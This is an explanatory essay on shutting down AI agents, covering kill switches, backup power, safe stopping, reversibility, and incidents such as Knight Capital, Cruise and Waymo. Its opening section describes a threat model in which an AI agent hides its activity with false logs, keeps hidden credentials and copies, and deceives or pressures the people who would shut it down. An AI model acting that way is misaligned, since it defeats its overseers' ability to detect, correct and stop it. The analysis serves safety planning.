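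1. **Detection and monitoring.** The developer and deployer watch for trouble, but the system may conceal what it is doing, or nobody may be watching closely enough.
2. **Voluntary disconnection.** The developer or cloud provider cuts the network connection or revokes credentials. The system may have other credentials that nobody knows about.
3. **Model shutdown.** The developer turns off the model, but copies may be running on computers it doesn't control.
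4. **Facility shutdown.** The data centre's operator turns off the site, unless the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
5. **Compelled network disconnection.** Internet carriers and exchanges cut off the site under orders. They have to find every connection, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested.
6. **Grid disconnection.** The utility, grid operator or government cuts the power, but the site may have a backup supply, or the system may be using computers abroad.

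In the white paper's example, a medium-sized firm has adapted an agent from a licensed model and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence gives the model's developer no operational control over the agent, and false logs hide the problem from the firm. Colgan and colleagues argue that the earlier responses could easily fail together in such a case, because a capable system might deceive or pressure the people who would order a shutdown.

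They also limit their claim to systems that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, since cutting the power at one site is unlikely to stop one that can. Even then, the authorities have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous than the ones where developers build new models. (Colgan and colleagues also conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough.)

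On-site backup power is a further obstacle because it can keep data centres running after they lose their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this happened. Northern Virginia, which has an exceptional concentration of data centres, has had several such events, the largest on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line out of service. About 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid without warning and moved to backup generation, according to the regional grid operator, PJM. That was nearly 4% of the electricity its customers were using at the time. Similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 involved about 1,500 megawatts each.

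*Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes how a faulty line caused six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds in July 2024. Data centres protect their computers and cooling equipment from such drops with batteries, which take over instantly and last long enough to start a generator. Some sites also count the drops and, after three within about a minute, typically switch to backup power until someone manually reconnects them. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours. The event affected about 60 separate data-centre connections, according to Bauer's *Data Center Event* (2025).

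In July 2024 and July 2026, the data centres' own equipment, not the grid, disconnected them, so these events are not quite tests of a kill switch. A substation fire in the same part of Virginia in the summer of 2025 is a closer comparison. *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* (Gottlieb) reports that data centres that relied on the substation ran on backup power for several days. The US government has treated leaving the grid as a way for data centres to keep working. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast sites to use their backup generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026).

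Ordering the operator to turn off the generators too would work only if the operator obeyed, and an operator who obeyed could have shut down the whole site instead. Cutting grid power is meant for cases where the operator can't or won't help.

Not every site has a backup supply. Rojas (2026), in *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips*, describes a large data centre with neither generators nor a battery room, which would presumably lose power as soon as the grid did. Some developers plan to run AI data centres off the grid, entirely on their own power plants, so a utility could not cut their power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports doubts about whether these plants will be reliable.

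## Does stopping leave the task in a safe state?

Shutting down an AI system ends its activity, but whatever it was controlling carries on. A drone whose autopilot has stopped is still in the air. A task is in a safe state if the system has stopped and the stop does not make the system's surroundings dangerous. Some tasks are in a safe state as soon as they halt, but others need more work to reach one, and the stopped system may have been doing that work.

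### Tasks that can stop and tasks that have to continue

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault or loss of power puts it into a safe state, usually by stopping it. A metal press that stops between strokes harms nobody and delays a few parts. Stopping an agent that drafts reports causes even less trouble, because an unfinished draft can sit on a server for a month.

Stopping is not safe for an aircraft in flight, a ventilator that breathes for a patient or the controls that keep an electricity grid's supply equal to demand. Such systems need to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, perhaps less well, until someone or something else takes over. Airliners carry several flight computers for this reason, and hospitals keep hand-operated breathing bags near their ventilators. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger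 (2020) give the example of a powerful AI system that manages a city's grid. They warn that many people might suffer or die if the system deferred to a single person's decision to shut it down.

Whether stopping is safe often depends on how long the task can wait. A patient on a ventilator can go without it for a few minutes at most, while a supplier can usually wait a few days for a payment. An agent that pays invoices is therefore safe to stop overnight, but if it stays off for two months and nobody else pays the bills, the electricity company may cut off the building's power.

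Timing also matters within a task. Suppose an agent turns off a company's intrusion alarms to install an update, and an administrator stops the agent before it turns them on again. The shutdown leaves the alarms off. Stopping the agent ten minutes earlier, while the alarms were still on, would have done no harm.

### The rules for stopping a machine

Machine builders have dealt with this problem for decades. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop overrides the machine's other functions, but it must not impair protective ones, such as releasing trapped people or putting out a fire. It stays in effect until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine.

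The stop must also end dangerous movement "without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention". Some equipment may therefore have to stay on. A magnetic chuck, for example, holds a workpiece in place, and the workpiece could fly off if the stop cut the chuck's power.

Another clause requires that an operator be able to decide to press the button without considering the effects. The designer must therefore deal with those effects in advance. By this standard, a shared payment credential is a poor emergency stop for an invoice agent, because the administrator has to consider whether cancelling it will also stop salaries.

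ISO also classifies the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace other safeguards. A saw needs a blade guard even if it has a stop button. Similarly, a company that gives an agent access to its bank account needs to limit that access, even if somebody can always switch the agent off. The standard doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk.

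A related standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three ways to stop. They differ in whether and when they cut power to the actuators, the motors and cylinders that move the machine. A category 0 stop is uncontrolled and removes the power immediately, according to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls. In a category 1 stop, the actuators keep their power while the machine comes to a controlled halt, and then lose it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power available afterwards, according to the manual for JVL's *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*. JVL adds that an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 is presumably excluded because a machine that still has power can move again.

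An abrupt stop can be more dangerous than a gradual one. The trade magazine Control Design gives the example of cold-rolling mills, which hold metal sheet under high tension. A category 1 stop can lower the tension gradually, whereas a category 0 stop cuts the power at once and leaves the sheet taut and liable to break. The magazine still recommends a category 0 stop in a fire, because people have to get out immediately.

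### Stop categories for a software agent

These categories apply fairly well to software agents if we treat credentials like electrical power, since an agent without credentials can't pay anyone. The table shows how the categories apply to an invoice agent.

| Category | On a machine | For the invoice agent | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power at once | The administrator cancels every credential and ends every program immediately | A step may be half finished |
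| 1 | The machine halts under control, then the actuators lose power | The agent completes or cancels its current payment and saves its records, then loses its credentials | The agent can still act while it winds down |
| 2 | The machine halts under control and the actuators keep their power | The agent pauses, and its credentials stay valid | The agent may start again |

A pause button in an agent's app is often a category 2 stop. It is useful when someone needs to check a doubtful payment, but a factory could not use a category 2 stop as an emergency stop.

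Category 1 relies on the system that is being stopped, so a faulty agent given thirty seconds to wind down could use them to send more payments. A separate program could do the winding down, with a deadline after which the credentials stop working whether or not it has finished.

Another solution is to make the work safe to interrupt. Databases do this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. If the power fails halfway through one, the old data is still there. An agent that worked only this way could safely take a category 0 stop at almost any moment. But a transaction can't undo an email to a supplier or bring back a lorry that has left the warehouse, so this works best for tasks that stay inside one organisation's computers.

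### What a scram leaves running

A nuclear reactor can remain dangerous even after its emergency stop, called a scram, has worked. The scram nearly ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive. As they decay, they keep giving off heat, known as decay heat, which no switch can turn off.

Immediately after shutdown, decay heat is roughly 7% of the reactor's power before shutdown, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. A reactor that had been producing 1,000 megawatts would still produce about 70. Decay heat may fall to 2% within the first hour and 1%, or 10 megawatts, within the first day, and then declines much more slowly. TPUB's *Reactor Operation Summary* gives lower numbers, 5 to 6% at first and less than 1% after about an hour. The amount depends partly on how long the reactor had been running and at what power.

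Operators therefore have to keep cooling the reactor until it reaches "cold shutdown", with its water below 100°C. *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, by the plant's operator TEPCO, explains that this involves injecting coolant, lowering the pressure and removing heat. All of these can require electricity, which a shut-down reactor no longer generates.

When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, control rods automatically shut down every operating unit at Fukushima Daiichi, according to lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid. Emergency diesel generators worked until the tsunami flooded them. Units 1 to 4 then lost power, and their motor-driven pumps, including those for emergency core cooling, stopped. Three reactor cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. TEPCO attributes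 the accident to the failure to cool the reactors.

The scram was still right, since a reactor at full power would have produced more than ten times as much heat. But it could only begin to make the plant safe, and the rest depended on equipment that the same disaster could destroy. An agent that drafts letters has nothing like decay heat, but when an agent running a chemical plant or a refrigerated warehouse stops, the reaction continues or the meat gets warmer. Whatever takes over the cooling has to work without the agent, and preferably without the agent's servers and network.

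### When is a stopped car safe?

A car can usually stop more safely than a reactor, but where it stops matters. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the widely used levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped condition a vehicle should reach when a trip cannot or should not continue. Reaching it reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to intervene and is responsible for reaching this condition if necessary. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach it alone. It may stop in its current path, leave the flow of traffic or return to a depot.

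Despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not carry the lowest possible risk, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), finds the definition circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach under the circumstances, then every system that can stop will achieve it.

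Smith proposes to distinguish the condition a system can reach from the one people should expect of it. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, nobody could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the best the car can do and all that people should expect. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the damaged system can do, but a working system could have reached the shoulder. Smith would call this a failure, though perhaps an acceptable one. When a vendor promises that an agent "stops safely", a company buying it could usefully ask which condition the vendor means, since the vendor may mean only that the agent stops as well as it can.

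### The Cruise car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her and ran her over. Koopman reconstructed the next few seconds from investigation reports that Cruise (2024) published.

The car came to a stop 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath. It started moving again one-twentieth of a second later, to reach a minimal risk condition at the side of the road. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. It might have gone as far as 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by slowing the car to a halt. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact and found the car already pulling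 over.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to either pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on factors such as the point of impact. In this case it misclassified the collision as a side impact. The recall covered 950 copies of the driving system. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary.

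This case shows that a procedure for reaching a safe state can cause harm if the system is wrong about its surroundings, though it doesn't test a kill switch because no person had ordered the car to stop. The car would have done better to stay where it was, even though clearing the road is normally good practice after a minor collision. Koopman argues that, given its sensor data, the car should at least have needed an override from remote staff before moving again.

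### The Waymo cars that waited

Making driverless cars wait for a person's answer creates a different problem when many cars need one at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that traffic lights went dark and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in front of or in the middle of intersections.

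Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with California's utilities regulator that a car waits until somebody answers each request. At about five in the afternoon, requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed.

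Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. The company says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

According to the city, the stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator, counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters at the burning substation had to spend time moving another. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it apparently on hold. The agency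 concedes that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but thinks its count is too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or send them back to their depots. This didn't clear the streets immediately, and SFMTA received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

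Each waiting car was following a cautious rule, and may well have been less likely to crash than one that guessed. But hundreds of cars were following the rule in the same streets while ambulances and fire engines needed to get through, so stopping did not leave the city in a safe state. Part of Waymo's remedy was to make its cars stop less. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and it has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests.

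### A state from which a person can proceed

Critch and Krueger start from a simple definition of shutdown, under which a system has shut down when it is no longer exerting control over its environment. They object that this could be extremely unsafe if the system is driving a car or flying an aircraft. What people generally want, they argue, is a shutdown that safely hands the situation to people or to other AI systems. They therefore suggest calling a shutdown safe if it leaves the system in "a state from which a human controller can proceed safely". (The European Union's AI Act similarly refers to a system coming to a halt in a safe state.)

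This definition sets a condition on the task as well as on the system. An autopilot that disengages in a steep turn has shut down by the simple definition, but by Critch and Krueger's it would first have to level the aircraft and make sure that a pilot had the controls, which might require it to keep flying for a while. A system performing a fail-operational task can therefore shut down safely even though the task never stops. SAE International similarly expects Level 3 cars to keep driving for at least several seconds after asking a person to intervene.

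The condition also covers the information people need to take over the task. Critch and Krueger compare the AI system to an employee with critical duties who suddenly falls ill. Colleagues can take over only if the employee's instructions make sense to people with less context and experience. An invoice agent could stop with no money in transit and still not meet the condition if nobody could tell from its records which suppliers it had paid.

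An advantage of the definition is that designers can test it by interrupting a system in many situations and checking whether a person can carry on. Because testing with people is expensive, Critch and Krueger suggest that another AI system could stand in for the human controller in early prototypes. However, this may make a system look safer than it is, because a substitute that reacts in a tenth of a second will cope with situations in which a human driver would crash.

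The definition doesn't specify who the human controller is. A trained pilot can proceed safely from a state in which a passenger could not. Critch and Krueger also doubt that a method for handing a car to one driver would work for an automated air traffic control system, whose human replacements would have to coordinate with one another. A designer can prepare a good state for someone to take over, but can't ensure that a suitable person will be there and ready in time.

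Much of a kill switch's appeal is that it can halt a system with almost no help from the system itself, but leaving the task in a safe state usually requires the system to do more work. A malfunctioning system may do that work badly, as the Cruise car did. Independent equipment can do part of it, just as a machine's brakes can work without its main controller. Even so, an operator who believes that an agent is emptying the company's bank account should probably cancel its credentials at once and accept half-finished payments, much as a steelworker in a burning mill should cut the power and leave the sheet under tension.

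## What does a shutdown leave undone?

Shutting down a faulty invoice agent prevents its next payment, but the money from the last one is already in somebody else's account. Whether the company can get it back depends on who received it and how payments work, not on how fast the shutdown was.

### Reversibility belongs to actions

Tomašev and colleagues define reversibility as "the degree to which the effects of the task execution can be undone". A kill switch stops the system but leaves those effects in place. People can undo some actions completely and compensate for others by taking a second action that roughly makes up for the first. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, defines an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if it would cost too much.

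| What the agent did | Type of action | What people can do after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted a letter in the company's own files | Undoable | Delete it or restore the earlier version |
| Flagged a good invoice as suspicious | Undoable | Remove the flag, if nobody has acted on it |
| Booked a flight | Compensable | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
| Paid a supplier twice | Compensable | Ask for a refund or deduct the sum from the next invoice |
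| Deleted the only copy of a database | Irreversible | Rebuild what they can from other records |
| Emailed a trade secret to a competitor | Irreversible | Ask the competitor not to use it |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever is responsible for the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The draft letter meets all three requirements. The double payment fails the second because the supplier or the bank has to cooperate. The trade secret fails the third because it has been disclosed, and restoring a backup cannot reverse that.

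The same action can be reversible at one company and irreversible at another. For example, a company can recover from a deleted database with little trouble if it has a recent backup, but without one the loss is a disaster. A company has to put such safeguards in place before the agent acts.

Restoring an old version can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else make a legitimate change afterwards, and then tried to reverse the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. Merging the versions instead kept the later change if it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. The longer an agent runs before anyone stops it, the more changes other people are likely to have made after its edits.

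Waghmare and Sufi also graded 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale of reversibility. Of these, 333 only read data, and the draft grades put 115 of the other 203 (57%) at the least reversible level. These grades are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher. The figures also describe which tools are available, and agents may use the reversible ones far more often.

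### How much harm comes before the stop

If an agent does harm at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the total before it stops:

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to execute)

Detection ends when someone notices something is wrong. Decision includes working out what is happening and whether to stop it. Execution runs from the order to stop until the system has stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. They add that a late intervention may prevent further damage but does not undo the earlier consequences.

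Suppose an invoice agent sends €300 a minute to the wrong accounts. A clerk notices after two hours, the finance manager takes 15 minutes to decide, and an administrator needs five minutes to shut everything down.

| Change | Minutes before the stop | Money sent wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 + 15 + 5 = 140 | €42,000 |
| An instant switch | 120 + 15 + 0 = 135 | €40,500 |
| Detection in 30 minutes | 30 + 15 + 5 = 50 | €15,000 |
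| A spending limit that halves the rate | 120 + 15 + 5 = 140 | €21,000 |

Even an instant switch would reduce the loss here by less than 4%, because the administrator took only five of the 140 minutes to carry out the shutdown. Faster detection would reduce it by 64%. A faster switch matters more once detection and decision are automatic, because if an alarm went off within a second and triggered the shutdown, nearly all the remaining loss would come from the five minutes of execution.

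The formula has limits. Harm is rarely steady, and it may continue after the stop if the agent has queued payments. Some harm is also complete almost at once. If an agent deletes a database in nine seconds, noticing after ten minutes is no better than noticing after an hour, unless the agent was about to delete something else.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, is an unusually well-documented example, although its system was ordinary trading software and not AI. The account here comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the company.

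Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the part of Power Peg that counted shares already traded, and had not tested the function since. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the server kept sending them to the market without registering that they were complete.

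The server turned 212 customer orders into millions. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. When Knight stopped sending orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it didn't own and would have to obtain. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

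Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. At that rate, a switch that worked one minute faster would have saved roughly 2% of the total. Knight had much better opportunities to limit the loss earlier. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

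Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as trading began. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from, and technicians looked for the cause while the system went on trading. Most of the 45 minutes therefore seems to have gone on understanding the problem and deciding what to do. The SEC said that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. (Why people hesitate to use a switch is a separate question.)

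One attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old code on all eight, so more incoming orders set off Power Peg. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since the trouble had started on the day it went into use. But undoing a change can do further harm when people don't yet know what they are undoing.

An automatic limit might have helped far more than a faster switch. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight built up unwanted positions at an average of about $148 million per minute, which would have passed the limit in about a second.

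When the orders stopped, the number of unwanted shares stopped growing, but their prices could still move, and somebody had to decide how to get rid of them. The orders had also given some other investors worse prices than they would otherwise have got, and some better ones. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under its market access rule.

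### What a trading kill switch cancels

European Union law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 calls it "kill functionality" and defines it as the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders, at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which would have helped the Knight staff who couldn't tell where their positions were coming from.

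ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may combine switches with procedures instead of connecting one button to everything, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, at once. The kill switch at CME Group, the American exchange operator, also blocks new orders, according to its *Enforcing Kill Switch*.

The European rule applies only to "unexecuted" orders, so the kill switch doesn't undo completed trades. Suppose an algorithm has ordered 10,000 shares and bought 6,000 when someone uses the switch. The switch cancels the order for the other 4,000, but the firm still owns the 6,000 and has to pay for them. If the algorithm was about to make a second trade to protect the firm against a fall in the price, the switch prevents that trade too, and the firm may be at greater risk of a loss than if the algorithm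 had run for another minute.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018) expects a firm's kill-switch procedure to state what will happen to outstanding and placed orders. It also expects risk managers to plan for a malfunction that stops trading, because the firm could then exceed its exposure limits or fail to meet its contracts. A person who knows the market has to manage any remaining orders, exposure and contracts.

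Cancelling a completed trade is harder because someone else is on the other side of it. The companion rules for trading venues, reproduced in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, separately allow a venue to cancel or revoke transactions when its own trading system or volatility controls malfunction. This doesn't cover a fault in a trading firm's software, such as the one at Knight.

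These rules matter for AI because trading firms increasingly use it, a subject that a briefing for national supervisors touches on (ESMA, 2026). The rules are also a useful model for other agents, such as one that pays invoices. Its queued payments are like unexecuted orders, and a good switch should cancel them. Its completed payments are like executed trades, which the switch does not reverse.

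### Unwinding a half-finished job

A job that involves several companies can't run as a single database transaction. Software usually handles such a job as a saga, which divides it into small steps and pairs each step with a compensating action that can make up for it. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the steps it has already completed. *POLAR* (2026), a proposal for blocking agents' riskier actions, traces the saga to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem.

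Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply this idea to AI agents. In their example, an agent books a flight and a hotel for a trip but can't book a car, so the customer has paid for a trip that won't work. Their system handles it as follows:

1. Before each booking, the system writes the action and its details in a permanent log and marks it as pending.
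2. When the booking succeeds, the system adds the result, such as the airline's confirmation number, and marks the action as completed.
3. When the car booking fails, the system tries again if the fault looks temporary, and then looks for an alternative.
4. If neither works, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight, using the confirmation numbers in the log.

The system works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. It also needs information on what the agent did, in what order, what each company sent back, and which action reverses which. If it can't find a compensating action for a step, it treats the step as having no lasting effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. It could be dangerous after an emergency shutdown, since an email to the wrong customer has no compensating action and would appear to need no attention.

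Suppose someone kills the agent just after it has sent the hotel its request and before the hotel replies. The log marks the request as "pending" and contains no confirmation number. The hotel may or may not have a booking, and the only way to find out is to ask. If someone restarts the agent and it tries again, the customer may end up with two rooms. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, lists duplicated irreversible actions among the failures that follow a restart. One common defence is to give each request a permanent number so that the hotel can recognise the second attempt as a repeat, but this works only if the hotel's software supports it. *Agent libOS* (2026), which reviews several such methods, concludes that a company's own log or transaction isn't enough by itself.

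A thorough shutdown can also prevent cleanup, because the cleanup program needs credentials to cancel the hotel. If it uses the agent's credentials, the administrator has to choose between stopping the agent and undoing its work. *Agent libOS* treats compensation as an operation that needs its own authorisation, which suggests a solution. The company could keep a separate credential that permits only cancellations and refunds, and leave that one active when revoking the agent's.

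When several agents work on the same records, reversing one agent's actions may disturb what the others have done since. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that the compensating actions used to reverse the agents' work may need to be coordinated. It also proposes sorting actions in advance into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. That is sensible, but few systems seem ready for it. Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined include any way to roll back an agent's actions.

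### Contracts and apparent authority

An agent can leave legal obligations behind when it is shut down. If a purchasing agent ordered 500 chairs at eleven and the seller accepted, the company can't escape the contract merely by switching the agent off at noon. It might argue that it never authorised the order, but that depends on what it had permitted the agent to do at eleven. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will ask whether the company that deployed the AI system authorised its conduct, and that they probably won't treat the system as a legal person with liability of its own.

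The law has long addressed a related problem with human representatives. Lawyers call a person who acts on another's behalf an agent and the other person the principal. An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the action taken. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

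The two kinds of authority can end at different times. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, a principal can end an agent's actual authority by telling the agent. This doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as the outsider can reasonably believe that the agent is still authorised (section 3.11). Suppose a company dismisses its buyer on Monday and tells nobody else. If the buyer orders more chairs on Tuesday from a supplier who has taken such orders for years, the company may have to pay for them.

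This rule doesn't apply directly to software. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, and Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even as an intermediary. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, quotes the traditional view that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, an AI agent is a tool like a fax machine, so the question of whether it has authority doesn't arise.

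A company would probably gain little from this distinction. If the software is only the company's instrument, its messages are the company's own, and outsiders have at least as much reason to rely on them. JOST's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that apparent authority fits customer-service chatbots well, because a company gives them its branding and an official role. It cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement discounts. But that chatbot was still in service, so the case doesn't settle what happens after a company withdraws a system's authority.

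If a company shut down its main purchasing agent but missed a sub-agent on a vendor's computers, the sub-agent could go on placing orders from the company's usual address. A supplier who didn't know about the shutdown would have good reason to fill them. The company should therefore tell its suppliers about the shutdown, as well as its administrators. A supplier who had read a clear notice would find it hard to argue that relying on the sub-agent was still reasonable.

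### Stopping while recovery is still possible

A switch can't reverse what has already happened, so one response is to withdraw an agent's power earlier, while people can still put things right. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, propose this for AI agents that help manage patients' care over weeks or months.

Whether an action can be reversed is a separate question from whether the patient's course of care can be recovered. A course of care is recoverable if the people and systems involved can still notice that something is wrong, interrupt the agent, reconstruct what happened and redirect treatment acceptably. Care may still be easy to recover after an irreversible action if the patient has good monitoring and other treatments are available, but it may become unrecoverable after a reversible action if nobody notices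 the effects in time.

Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity for correction the "recovery margin" and divide it into three parts. Biological reserve is whether the patient's body can still respond to a correction. Operational reserve is whether staff can reach, test and treat the patient in time. Epistemic reserve is whether staff have enough reliable information to know what to do. A good score on one shouldn't make up for a dangerous shortage of another, because a healthy patient whom nobody can contact is still at risk.

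The paper's example is a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests. The patient is travelling when a test is due. The AI agent postpones the test as its rules allow, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step is defensible, and no single one needs undoing. But closing the task may remove the only reminder that the patient still needs a test, and the patient's position gets worse every day without one.

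Under the proposal, a separate program would keep a list of such obligations, each with a deadline and a responsible person, and the agent could not close them on its own. If the deadline came too close and nobody had confirmed the test, the program would narrow the agent's permissions. The patient would keep taking the drug, and the agent could still contact them and make recommendations. But it couldn't postpone the test again or change the dose until a clinician had reviewed the case.

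Liu and Liu call the point at which this happens a "reauthorization boundary". It has to leave enough time to detect the problem, notify someone, reconstruct the case, make a decision and act on it. In the earlier formula, the time needed to detect, decide and execute has to fit within the time the patient has left, with some to spare for the treatment to work. This test is more useful than the speed of the switch because it compares the time people need with the time they have.

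The proposal is still a concept, and nobody has tested whether the recovery margin predicts trouble or whether managing agents this way protects patients better than existing safeguards. Liu and Liu don't set thresholds, which for warfarin would have to come from clinicians and trials. They expect little benefit for short tasks that a clinician reviews at the end. They also acknowledge that narrowing an agent's permissions could harm patients where no clinician is available to take over.

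## Can people take the task up again?

To resume a task after an AI system has stopped, people need five things:

- enough time to take over before something goes badly wrong
- awareness of the current situation
- the skill to do the work
- enough staff for the amount of work
- records and tools that they can use without the AI system

People need time, awareness of the current situation, skills and tools to take a task up again, and having plenty of one rarely makes up for lacking another. A clerk who comes back from retirement may be excellent at checking invoices but not know which ones the agent was disputing last week. In the first minutes after a shutdown, time and awareness tend to matter most, because whoever is on duty has to manage with the skills and tools they already have. Over the following months, people have plenty of time to study the situation, but those who could do the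 job may have left or forgotten how.

### Taking over a moving car

Researchers have studied how people take over from automated systems, especially in cars. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, perhaps reading or watching a film, while the simulated car drives itself. An alarm then signals the volunteer to take over, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button.

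Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Their 26 drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper while it drove itself at a simulated 70 miles per hour. When prompted to resume control, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). A real car at that speed would travel about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. Stanton wants designers to allow for the full range of drivers instead of the average one.

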